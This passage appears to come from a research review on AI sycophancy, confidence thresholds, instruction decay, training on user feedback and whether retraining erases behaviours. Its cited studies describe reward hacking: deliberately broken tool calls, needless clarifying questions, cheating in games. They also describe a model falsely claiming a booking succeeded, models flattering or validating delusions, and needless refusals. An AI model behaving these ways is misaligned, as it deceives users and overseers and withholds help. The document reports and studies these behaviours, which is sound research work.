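*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a request for blunt criticism. A language model played users who press an assistant for agreement or praise over five messages. One user, anxious about a performance review, wants the assistant to justify manipulating test data. Another model judged whether the assistant had given in or flattered the user. Under an ordinary system prompt, eight leading models failed in 26 to 64 per cent of the 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy.

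A system prompt telling the models to put accuracy first reduced failures in all eight. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27.4 to 3.1 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent. The most common failure was abandoning a sound position when the user insisted without new evidence, and it fell from 33 to 5 per cent of conversations on average.

The same prompt made the models' replies colder. In 110 other conversations, the judge checked whether the assistant acknowledged what the user had shared, such as fear or self-doubt, without distorting it. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate on this test rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent, and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent. A third prompt, which asked for both firmness and proportionate warmth, avoided most of this effect. It cut sycophancy to 24.9 per cent for Gemini and 8.2 per cent for GPT-6 Astra without making either model's replies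 colder than before. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned that prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

Short instructions are less reliable. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) asked six models contested yes-or-no questions and hinted at what the user believed. Adding the instruction "Do not be sycophantic" and a sentence against following the user's premise only partly reduced agreement, even in the most responsive models, and increased it in Llama 4 Scout. The instructions helped least when the user sounded most certain, which is also when the models agreed most.

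Ten worked examples did much better than the plain instruction. Each showed the model considering what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. Bhalla and Gligorić divide how often a model gives an answer when the user hints at it by how often it gives that answer when the user hints against it, and their score is the base-10 logarithm of this ratio. At medium certainty, Llama's score fell from 0.97, a ratio of about nine, to 0.07, a ratio of about 1.2. But Claude Haiku 4.5 already gave answers less often when the user hinted at them, and the examples strengthened that tendency. The examples also let the models reason before answering, while the plain instruction allowed only a single word, so the reasoning may account for some of the improvement.

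An instruction against sycophancy can also produce hedging. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) added such an instruction to questions that contained a user's false belief. This often reduced the rate of wrong answers matching that belief, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But when DeepSeek and Doubao answered without reasoning first, about 21 per cent of their previously correct answers became expressions of uncertainty.

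Sycophancy and useful open-mindedness may be hard to separate. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, compared how often models adopted an answer from the user and from a source described as reliable, such as an expert or a textbook. In half the questions, the model had started out wrong and the suggested answer was right. Prompts that warned only about the user made models adopt answers from both the user and the reliable source less often, and the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 in four leading models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer less often than Claude Sonnet 5 did (21 per cent against 78 per cent), but it also adopted the reliable source's answer less often (27 per cent against 98 per cent).

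Pulipaka and colleagues did not find this side effect. Some of their simulated users presented new facts that justified a change of mind, and the judge never faulted a model for ignoring them, even under the accuracy prompt. The type of evidence may explain the difference. A user in a long conversation can supply a document or an argument, while the reliable sources in the multiple-choice test mostly asserted an answer without support. An instruction to resist pressure might make a model ignore an unsupported correction from a reliable source, even if the model still responds to detailed evidence.

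### Stating the cost of an error

Under the scoring rule described earlier, if a wrong answer loses 100 points and a right one gains 1, a model told this should answer only when it is more than 99 per cent sure. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 leading models on mathematics, medical and science questions with penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically declined to answer less than 1 per cent of the time. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and also found almost no change in how often models declined, even when they told the models to use their own confidence to decide.

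The models had some of the information they needed. Wang and colleagues took each model's stated confidence and applied the correct threshold to it from outside the model. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. The score stayed negative because the stated confidence was too high.

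Telling a model which replies it may give affects how often it abstains far more than telling it how sure it must be to answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 saved versions of four small open models on short factual questions. The prompt gave the scoring rule and an instruction to abstain if the chance of being right was below a stated threshold. With a threshold of 75 per cent, the models declined 20 per cent of the questions. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate to 91 per cent. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent lowered the rate by 0.8 points.

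The line made models that had guessed too much hedge too much instead. At the 50 per cent threshold, they answered only 7 per cent of the questions. Moon also had software decide which answers to give, using each model's estimate of whether its answer was right, adjusted to match the model's record. The software released 46 per cent of the models' answers, and 71 per cent of those were right, so the models had been withholding many answers worth giving. But the adjustment depends on suitable data. When Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of questions and used them on another, the software sometimes did worse than the "I abstain" line.

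Poor self-knowledge is only part of the problem. In another test, Moon told the models the chance that their answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, they averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt contained no question.

Larger models sometimes do follow a threshold. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested guessed less when the question stated a penalty, but they still guessed too much. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that GPT-4o and three other models declined more multiple-choice questions as the stated threshold rose. Their prompt told the models to estimate their confidence silently, compare it with the threshold, and choose option 5 if it fell short. Gemma 3 27B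 hardly responded to the wording used for the other models, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best.

They also showed that confidence can cause a model to answer. When they strengthened or weakened the internal signal for confidence in Gemma, the share of questions it declined ranged from 7.0 to 66.5 per cent. A model can therefore have a usable internal measure of its uncertainty and still fail to adjust when a prompt raises the penalty for errors. The weak step seems to be turning the penalty into a change in behaviour. A prompt that supplies this step helps some models, but it was not enough for Moon's smaller ones.

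A penalty for wrong answers works better in the training reward than in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, each with a different penalty. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 reduced wrong answers from 11.4 to 2.75 per cent, while the share of problems the model declined rose to 34 per cent. When they instead trained a single model to read the penalty from the prompt, it responded in the right direction but only weakly.

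### How long an instruction lasts

The accuracy prompt that Pulipaka and colleagues used held up fairly well over five replies, but many conversations are longer. *SEQUOR* (2026) tracked how well models followed rules on matters such as style and format over 50 turns. Compliance fell even when models had only one rule from the start. When users added or replaced rules during the conversation, compliance fell by 27 per cent on average between the first turn and the last. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) notes that replacing a rule restored compliance to its initial level, but it then declined faster.

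The old behaviour tends to return as the instruction loses influence. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) assigned characters to models and found that their answers drifted back towards the ones they gave without a character, even in conversations far shorter than the models could handle. One proposed cause, which *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) takes from earlier work, is that the system prompt loses influence as other text builds up. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that the drift levelled off and that reminders of the goal reduced it. These experiments used formatting rules, characters and other tasks, so they don't show how fast a request for criticism wears off. Repeating the request now and then would be a simple precaution.

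Stored memories can help or harm the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports the harm in its title, but *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that a record of earlier disagreement can help. With one memory system, sycophancy on moral questions was 24.8 per cent when the stored conversation showed the assistant supporting the user's mistake and 15.7 per cent when it showed the assistant objecting. Sycophancy fell sharply when the user had admitted the error. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tested a general warning not to let stored preferences override evidence. When the model had the full earlier dialogue, the warning improved performance by 31.6 points on tasks where memory and evidence conflicted. But with three separate memory systems, it lowered average performance across all tasks by 1 to 4 points, possibly because it also discouraged the model from using memories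 it needed.

Earlier turns can entrench a behaviour too. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted ways to cheat in text-based games. Three models each played 20 runs of ten word games, keeping the earlier games in their context. A model often played several games before it first cheated, but after that it almost always cheated again. The weights did not change, so the repetition came from the record of earlier games, which a fresh conversation would remove.

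This could be a habit forming within a conversation or a deliberate strategy. The first success may have revealed that the cheat existed, and a player who wants to win has every reason to reuse a method that works. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by announcing after the first cheat that such wins no longer count. Roth and colleagues did forbid cheating outright in single games, and all five models they tested cheated less, but some cheating continued.

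### Decisions that resist an operator's instruction

An operator may have good reason to want stricter or looser rules than the model's developer chose. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tested whether a system prompt could change the moderation decisions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Each model first decided, without any policy, whether to remove or allow 500 medical claims and 500 posts from a hate-speech dataset. The researchers then retested the removed items under a more permissive policy and the allowed items under a more restrictive one. They called the share of these decisions that stayed the same *alignment inertia*.

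The researchers repeated the test after light fine-tuning, which trained a small set of added weights on examples of the new policy. The table shows the percentage of decisions that did not change. An asterisk marks cases where they had only about a third of the 1,500 training examples they wanted.

| Model and domain | New policy | Prompt only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | Permissive | 30.6 | 66.9* |
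| Llama, medical | Restrictive | 89.8 | 54.8 |
| Llama, hate speech | Permissive | 49.1 | 39.4 |
| Llama, hate speech | Restrictive | 52.0 | 78.7 |
| Mistral, medical | Permissive | 20.0 | 41.0* |
| Mistral, medical | Restrictive | 32.6 | 50.5* |
| Mistral, hate speech | Permissive | 26.6 | 36.0 |
| Mistral, hate speech | Restrictive | 41.9 | 88.4 |

Fine-tuning increased resistance in six of the eight cases, including three with enough training data. But these figures probably overstate resistance, because the researchers counted every item a model had allowed as a conflict with the restrictive policy. That policy bans slurs and derogatory or offensive language, so a model that keeps allowing an inoffensive post is following it. After fine-tuning, Llama reversed its decision on 75.0 per cent of the hate speech and 79.2 per cent of the offensive posts it had first allowed, but on only 5.1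 per cent of the posts that were neither. It seems to have learned the policy fairly well, even though the table gives its resistance as 78.7 per cent.

The best evidence of real resistance is Llama's handling of medical claims under the restrictive policy. Among the claims it had originally allowed, the prompt changed 10.2 per cent of its decisions and fine-tuning changed 45.2 per cent. If the fine-tuned model was applying the policy roughly as intended, the prompt alone failed to produce about three quarters of the necessary changes. The model gave the decisions it kept under the prompt a fairly high average probability of 82.8 per cent.

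### What flexibility says about habit

An accuracy prompt reduced sycophancy by 24 to 57 points in the eight models, without any further training. If flattery were a fixed response to a request for feedback, the prompt should have made little difference until flattery had led to a new result. The drop therefore counts against the simplest habit account, at least for the models and conversations that Pulipaka and colleagues tested.

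The behaviour could still be a habit in a more complicated way, with "put accuracy first" itself acting as a cue for a different trained response. Learned caution can depend on irrelevant cues. Moon trained OLMo 3 to decline questions when its chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75 per cent, the model answered about 1 per cent of the questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised this to more than 93 per cent, although the sentence has nothing to do with how much an error matters.

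Telling a model only the consequence of a behaviour is closer to the instructed devaluation test, and these studies give much less evidence of flexibility. Stating large penalties often failed to reduce guessing. Roth and colleagues told models that their existence depended on winning. This had little effect on cheating, though it slightly reduced it in two models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. A model that agrees in order to please the user should agree less when only the grader sees its answer, but the four models deferred about equally in both conditions. Both versions of the prompt also said that only factual correctness would count, which may have weakened any difference.

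The models may have treated the user's claim as evidence, so that result doesn't show that deference is a habit. They followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy, and when the user and a more credible source disagreed, they more often sided with the source. A response that varies with the quality of the evidence is more flexible than a habit, even if it gives a user's unsupported opinion too much weight.

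Instructions can easily change a model's tone, how firmly it holds its position and how often it declines to answer, because a general shift in one direction is enough. They are less effective at getting a model to decline the right questions or accept the right corrections, because each case requires weighing its confidence against the stakes or the evidence. A user with a weak business plan would therefore probably do better to ask for blunt criticism than to mention that $30,000 is at stake.

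## What feedback from users rewards

A user who asks for blunt criticism changes one conversation. The user's reaction changes the model for everyone only if it reaches the developer and affects the next update. Such reactions can strengthen or weaken a behaviour. In April 2025, users' ratings helped to make ChatGPT more flattering, and users' complaints helped to end that version within days. Feedback tends to remove a behaviour only when users see how it harms them, dislike it and say so, and users often do none of these things when a model flatters them.

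### How a reaction reaches the model

Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, write complaints, and come back the next day or stay away. A developer can turn this feedback into a reward that shapes the next round of training without anyone reading the conversations. Alternatively, staff can look at the complaints and the totals, and decide to release a version, withdraw it or write new training data.

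Many release decisions rely on an A/B test, in which the developer gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares their reactions. OpenAI looks at ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The test can show which version people prefer, but not whether either one gave them good advice.

The time between model updates varies widely. GPT-4o went months between major updates, while Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, has released new versions of one model as often as every five hours.

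### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The April update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of memory. Another change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An extra reward can do this without outweighing the main one. Suppose the main signal scores a frank verdict on a weak business plan 1 point above praise, while users' ratings score praise 2 points above frankness. If ratings make up a share $w$ of the total reward, the bonus for praise is

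$$2w - (1-w) = 3w - 1$$

OpenAI has not published its reward weights, so the figures in this example are invented. A model praises 60 per cent of weak plans before this training, and the optimisation pressure $\beta$ is 1. If user ratings carry no weight in the reward, the trained model praises 36 per cent. If they carry a fifth of the weight, it praises 50 per cent, even though the total reward still favours frankness. If they carry half the weight, it praises 71 per cent.

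Before launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, none of which tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Staff watched early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear to them that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

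Complaints led OpenAI staff to withdraw the flattering model, rather than acting as a reward in training. Restoring the old weights spared OpenAI the slow work of training away a firmly learned behaviour. The episode is therefore not evidence that complaints can teach a model to stop flattering users.

OpenAI attributes the misleading A/B test to a lack of signals detailed enough to reveal sycophancy. Another likely reason is that a thumbs-up comes from the person who has just been praised, whereas the Reddit user with the joke business plan showed ChatGPT's praise to strangers, who had no reason to enjoy it.

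Users' messages don't always oppose flattery, however. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes a wave of puzzling emails that reached OpenAI's leaders in March 2025, a month before the update. The writers described incredible conversations with a chatbot that understood them as no person ever had. The Decoder describes these emails, which sounded like praise for the product, as a warning sign because the chatbot was validating delusions.

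Users' protests also saved GPT-4o the first time OpenAI tried to remove it. Fortune (2026) reports that they protested again when the company announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026. By then only about 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, chose it each day. The protesters objected partly because the newer model seemed cold. A developer who counted messages about GPT-4o that month might have concluded that users in general wanted more warmth.

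### Training on hearts and accepted code

Meta has tested a reward based on the hearts that live users can attach to its chatbot's messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on the predicted hearts. All three also had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, as judged by reward models trained on paid annotators' choices.

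In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the middle version received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the version that gave hearts no weight, and the strongest received 28 per cent more. The strongest version's tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The average helpfulness score fell by about 4 per cent in the middle version and 16 per cent in the strongest.

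The strongest version also learned to say goodbye more often. People often give a heart to close a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The share of the model's messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent, and it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

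Users give only about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages, and a 28 per cent increase raises that to about 128. The researchers treated every message without a heart as a negative example, so a correct answer to a dull question usually got the same label as a false one. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

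Live feedback can also train a model to hold back. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the method with a simplified reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. This corresponds to a penalty $c$ of one third in the earlier threshold rule, so the model does better to show nothing when the chance of acceptance is below 25 per cent. The new model, released in September 2025, made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. These figures suggest that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and rejected fewer.

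In March 2026, Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that programmers kept the new version's edits 2.28 per cent more often and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies. But Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to make broken tool calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because Cursor discarded any example that contained one. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

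Composer also learned to exploit the reward by asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling if staff had not noticed and changed the reward. Live feedback had produced the same fault as a badly chosen scoring rule, because the reward did not account for how unnecessary questions inconvenience users.

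The Cursor team argues that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each trick the model finds works like a bug report. This is plausible for programming, where people soon find out whether the code does what they wanted. But even in programming, staff had to recognise both tricks and rewrite the reward.

### When users' reactions discourage a behaviour

For feedback to eliminate a behaviour, the user must notice the harm it does, dislike it and report it. The report must then affect either the reward or a decision about the model. If any step fails, feedback can end up rewarding the behaviour. Suppose an assistant praises 1,000 weak business plans and 200 users click thumbs-up the same day. Later, 500 users lose money, a fifth of them connect the loss with the advice, and a tenth of those complain, so the developer receives 200 thumbs-up and only 10 complaints.

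The signal breaks down at a different point for each of the three behaviours. The table gives the usual case for each, judged from the evidence in this section rather than measured.

| Behaviour | Does the user see the cost? | Does the user dislike it? | Does the user report it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless hedging | Usually, and at once | Often | Fairly often |
| Flattery | Late, if at all | Often not | The first report is often a thumbs-up |
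| Overconfidence | Only after checking the answer | Yes, once the error is known | Only the errors that come to light |

Hedging should be the easiest of the three for users to discourage. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced an update in response to complaints that the previous model refused harmless questions and sounded preachy. When a user asked for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot, the older model first explained at length what it could not do. The newer one agreed to help and asked for the arrow's weight and speed. OpenAI says that unnecessary refusals fell significantly, but it gives no figures for them and doesn't explain how it changed the model.

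Users may complain about caution even when a refusal or warning was justified. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since people seldom send a heart after a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counter the bias.

Users may like flattery that harms them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of each kind were rarer than one in a thousand. In some, the assistant emphatically confirmed stories of persecution. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

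Some users in that study sent personal messages that Claude had drafted, and later regretted it, saying that the words did not sound like their own. A rating given when the draft appeared could not have reflected that regret. In the data, higher ratings and potential harm go together, but this does not show that the harmful part of a conversation earned the rating.

People may want agreement most when a lot depends on the answer. Agreement has only a modest advantage in human choices overall. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, the advantage grew from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. Among the paid workers in Anthropic's data, who only played the part of a user, it shrank from 12.5 points to 2.9. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that someone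 about to invest savings wants reassurance more than a rater would.

### Errors that users cannot see

People dislike confident errors once they discover them, and developers can use their reports to test new models. For GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI built a test from conversations that users had flagged as containing factual mistakes. The new model's rate of false statements on this test was lower than earlier models' by 22.5 per cent when using web search and by 9.6 per cent without it. But the test can't include mistakes that no user noticed, because nobody would have flagged them.

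In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

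The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling, which was harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in a therapy-like task, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

In the therapy-like task, some simulated users gave good ratings to an assistant that encouraged their harmful impulses. Even when only 2 per cent of users did so, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests did not change, and an A/B test that averages over all users could easily miss the problem too. Williams and colleagues designed the users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, not how often it happens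 in real products.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, studied small models that served simulated users by day and trained each night on whichever of their attempts a judge had accepted. In one arrangement, the judge was a separate model that received the user's request and reaction but not the result.

The first tests used a simulated shop, where users knew whether they had received the right product. Some users who received nothing still thanked the assistant warmly for trying, and an early version of the judge counted their thanks as approval. With that version, three of five models almost stopped buying anything after the first night. Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether a user's reaction was a clear verdict on the result. With this judge, four of five models scored between 53 and 60 out of 100 after two weeks, close to the 63 that models reached by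 learning from true outcomes.

In a customer-service task, interpreting reactions more accurately was not enough, because the result was in a database that customers could not see. One customer asked the agent to cancel several flights and thanked it sincerely, although it had not completed the task. The judge interpreted such thanks correctly, yet about 80 per cent of the conversations it accepted were failures. The success rate of the larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 23 to 4 per cent in 30 days.

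Hidden failures don't explain all of that decline, because models that learned only from true successes also fell, from 23 to 13 per cent. In the shop, the four successful models fell to between 9 and 22 points by day 60, although few of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp could not explain this, but it may matter that clear approval was rare and gave the models only about two lessons a day.

### Why a careful user can still be misled

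Users can give bad ratings without being vain or careless. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that an agreeable assistant can mislead even a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence. The user's only mistake is to assume that the assistant chooses its evidence without regard to what the user believes.

In their model, a user starts with some evidence $d_0$, settles on a hypothesis and tells the assistant about it. An unbiased assistant would reply with evidence drawn from the world. A sycophantic one replies with evidence $d_1$ of the kind that would be expected if the user's hypothesis were true. If users pick each hypothesis $h$ as often as the first evidence warrants, and then update by the rules of probability, their average belief does not move:

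$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

Individual users' beliefs do change, however. Suppose the first evidence makes a business plan 60 per cent likely to be strong, so six users in ten tell the assistant that it is strong and four say that it is weak. All of them assume that a strong plan attracts favourable remarks 80 per cent of the time and a weak one 30 per cent. The assistant chooses remarks to fit what each user said. After ten remarks, a typical user in either group is more than 99 per cent sure of being right. Across all users, the average estimate that the plan is strong is still 60 per cent, whether or not it is.

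Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people who had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, and the first example was 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, people stated a guess, rated their confidence and received another example from a chatbot. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns little from 8-10-12, because it fits both the guess and the true rule.

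When the chatbot gave random sets of even numbers, 29.5 per cent of people found the rule. Only 5.9 per cent did with GPT-5.1 when it had no instructions about which examples to choose. Confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 with the uninstructed chatbot and fell by 56.8 points with random examples. Since most people in both groups were wrong, losing confidence was the more reasonable response. More people dropped out of the random group before giving a final rating, which may have affected the size of the gap in confidence. A number puzzle also has much lower stakes than a business decision.

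A user in this position can sincerely give a thumbs-up, because the conversation felt productive and the evidence seemed to support the plan. Batista and Griffiths cite an earlier study by Rathje and colleagues, in which people rated sycophantic chatbots' answers as better and were more willing to use those chatbots again.

Tracking users for longer is one possible remedy, though a misled user may stay satisfied for a long time and keep coming back. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Daily and weekly return rates had already become key measures of ChatGPT's success, according to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times investigation.

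Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a limit on what behaviour alone can reveal. Their simulated user chooses repeatedly among several options and learns from the results, but may misperceive them. Suppose an option succeeds with probability $\mu$, and the user recognises a success with probability $u$ and mistakes a failure for a success with probability $v$. The option then seems to succeed with probability

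$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

If an adviser is right 20 per cent of the time, and a client recognises every success but mistakes half the failures for successes, the adviser will seem right 60 per cent of the time. The client will behave exactly like a client who judges accurately and whose adviser is right 60 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only the two clients' choices can't tell them apart, however many choices they observe.

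The proof covers a fixed misperception. For confirmation bias, where people discount bad news more heavily the surer they are, Biechy and colleagues propose deliberately making an option fail several times. A strongly biased user will keep choosing it after an unbiased one has given up. Developers could hardly run this test on real users, because it would mean giving them bad advice.

Outcomes are more practical evidence. Kongsilp suggests learning from what users do later, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking, because people don't do these things out of politeness. Cursor already measures something similar when it compares versions of Composer by how often their edits stay in the code. For a business plan, the equivalent would be whether the business made money, but that might take years to become clear, and the user may never mention it to the assistant.

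## Whether retraining erases a behaviour or only suppresses it

Suppose a developer finds a signal that rewards frankness and retrains an assistant until it hardly ever praises a weak business plan. The retraining may have removed whatever produced the praise, or it may only have made the praise unlikely. The assistant's answers look the same either way, but a suppressed behaviour can return after another round of training or in a setting that the retraining didn't cover.

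### How extinguished behaviour returns in animals

*Extinction* is the decline of a learned response once its usual outcome stops. An extinguished response can come back. *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse* (Rajagopal and Polk, 2024) describes fear returning when the animal leaves the place where extinction happened (*renewal*), or in that same place after a long delay (*spontaneous recovery*). Psychologists also look for *savings*, where an animal relearns a response faster than it first learned it.

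*Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* describes a renewal experiment with a row of levers. Only the middle lever earned a reward, and most of the rats' other presses fell on the levers beside it. During extinction, their presses became more scattered. When the rats returned to the training setting, they briefly pressed in the old pattern again, so extinction had not erased what they knew about where to press. But renewal doesn't always occur. In *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding in Alcohol- and Sucrose-Trained Male Rats*, 12 rats went through training and extinction in one place and then responded less in a new one.

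*Explaining the effectiveness of fear extinction through latent-cause inference* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Gershman and colleagues that showed spontaneous recovery. Rats heard a tone three times, each time ending in a foot shock, and learned to freeze when they heard it. A day later, they heard the tone 24 times without a shock. Their fear faded, but it had returned when the experimenters tested them 30 days later.

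Another group of rats also received shocks on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 of the extinction session, so the shocks became rarer before they stopped. These rats showed less fear a month later, despite having had five more shocks. Song and colleagues propose that an abrupt change leads a rat to infer that it is in a new, safe situation, so it learns about that situation and leaves the original memory unchanged. A gradual change would look like the old situation becoming safer, so the rat would revise the original memory. Their model reproduces the differences between the groups but not the exact amount of freezing.

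*Trace Eyeblink Conditioning in Mice Is Dependent upon the Dorsal Medial Prefrontal Cortex, Cerebellum, and Amygdala* describes nine mice that had learned to blink at a signal. Within three extinction sessions, they blinked on fewer than 5 per cent of trials. When training resumed, every mouse blinked on more than half of the trials within one to three sessions. They relearned the response faster than they had first learned it, an effect called savings.

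Extinction also tends to take longer after irregular reward. In runway experiments cited by *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, mice that had found a reward on only some runs kept running fast for longer once the rewards stopped. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* gives the common explanation that irregular reward makes extinction harder to tell apart from training. A rat that has always found food after pressing a lever can notice the change after one empty press. If only one press in ten had produced food, 29 presses in a row would go unrewarded about 5 per cent of the time even if nothing had changed. *Avian Emotions* calls the effect ubiquitous, but it was absent in two mouse experiments that controlled how much reward the animals received per unit of time.

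The simple stored-value learner described earlier can't produce these results. If food follows half of its presses, its stored value settles near 0.5 and it stops after 5 unrewarded presses, compared with 12 after constant reward. Once the value has fallen to zero, nothing remains that could return later or speed up relearning. Animals must therefore store more than one value. In Rajagopal and Polk's model, extinction adds a second memory that competes with the original fear and is tied to the place where extinction happened. This second memory is inactive elsewhere, which produces renewal, and it weakens with time, which produces spontaneous recovery.

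### Two speeds of forgetting in language models

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, looked for surviving traces inside networks trained on an artificial language. Each sequence starts as one symbol. Rules replace each symbol with a pair of symbols, and after four rounds there are 16 visible tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable rules, much as several phrases can express one idea.

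The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next token. They then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three of the six rules for each symbol. The other three stopped appearing in the training data, but the researchers didn't penalise them.

Before fine-tuning, about half of the rules in the sequences the models generated were ones that the researchers would later delete. During fine-tuning, that share soon fell almost to zero. The rules that produce the visible tokens disappeared first, and those that govern longer stretches of the sequence disappeared later. When the researchers kept three rules, the deleted rules at each level took about 1.7 times as long to disappear as those at the level below.

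To see what remained inside the models, Luo and colleagues replaced one rule in a sequence with a deleted rule that had the same meaning, then compared the models' internal representations of the two versions. The representations stayed almost identical for orders of magnitude more training steps. The models could also still interpret the deleted rules, predicting a sequence's ending about as well as possible when those rules appeared early in it. The representations separated and the predictions got worse only much later.

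The two kinds of forgetting depend differently on the learning rate $\eta$. With the optimiser Adam, each update moves a weight by roughly $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. If successive updates point the same way, the distance $d$ that the weight has moved grows in proportion to the number of updates $t$. If they point in random directions, it grows only with the square root of $t$:

$$\text{steady push: } d \approx \eta\,t \;\Rightarrow\; t \approx \frac{d}{\eta}, \qquad \text{random drift: } d \approx \eta\sqrt{t} \;\Rightarrow\; t \approx \frac{d^2}{\eta^2}$$

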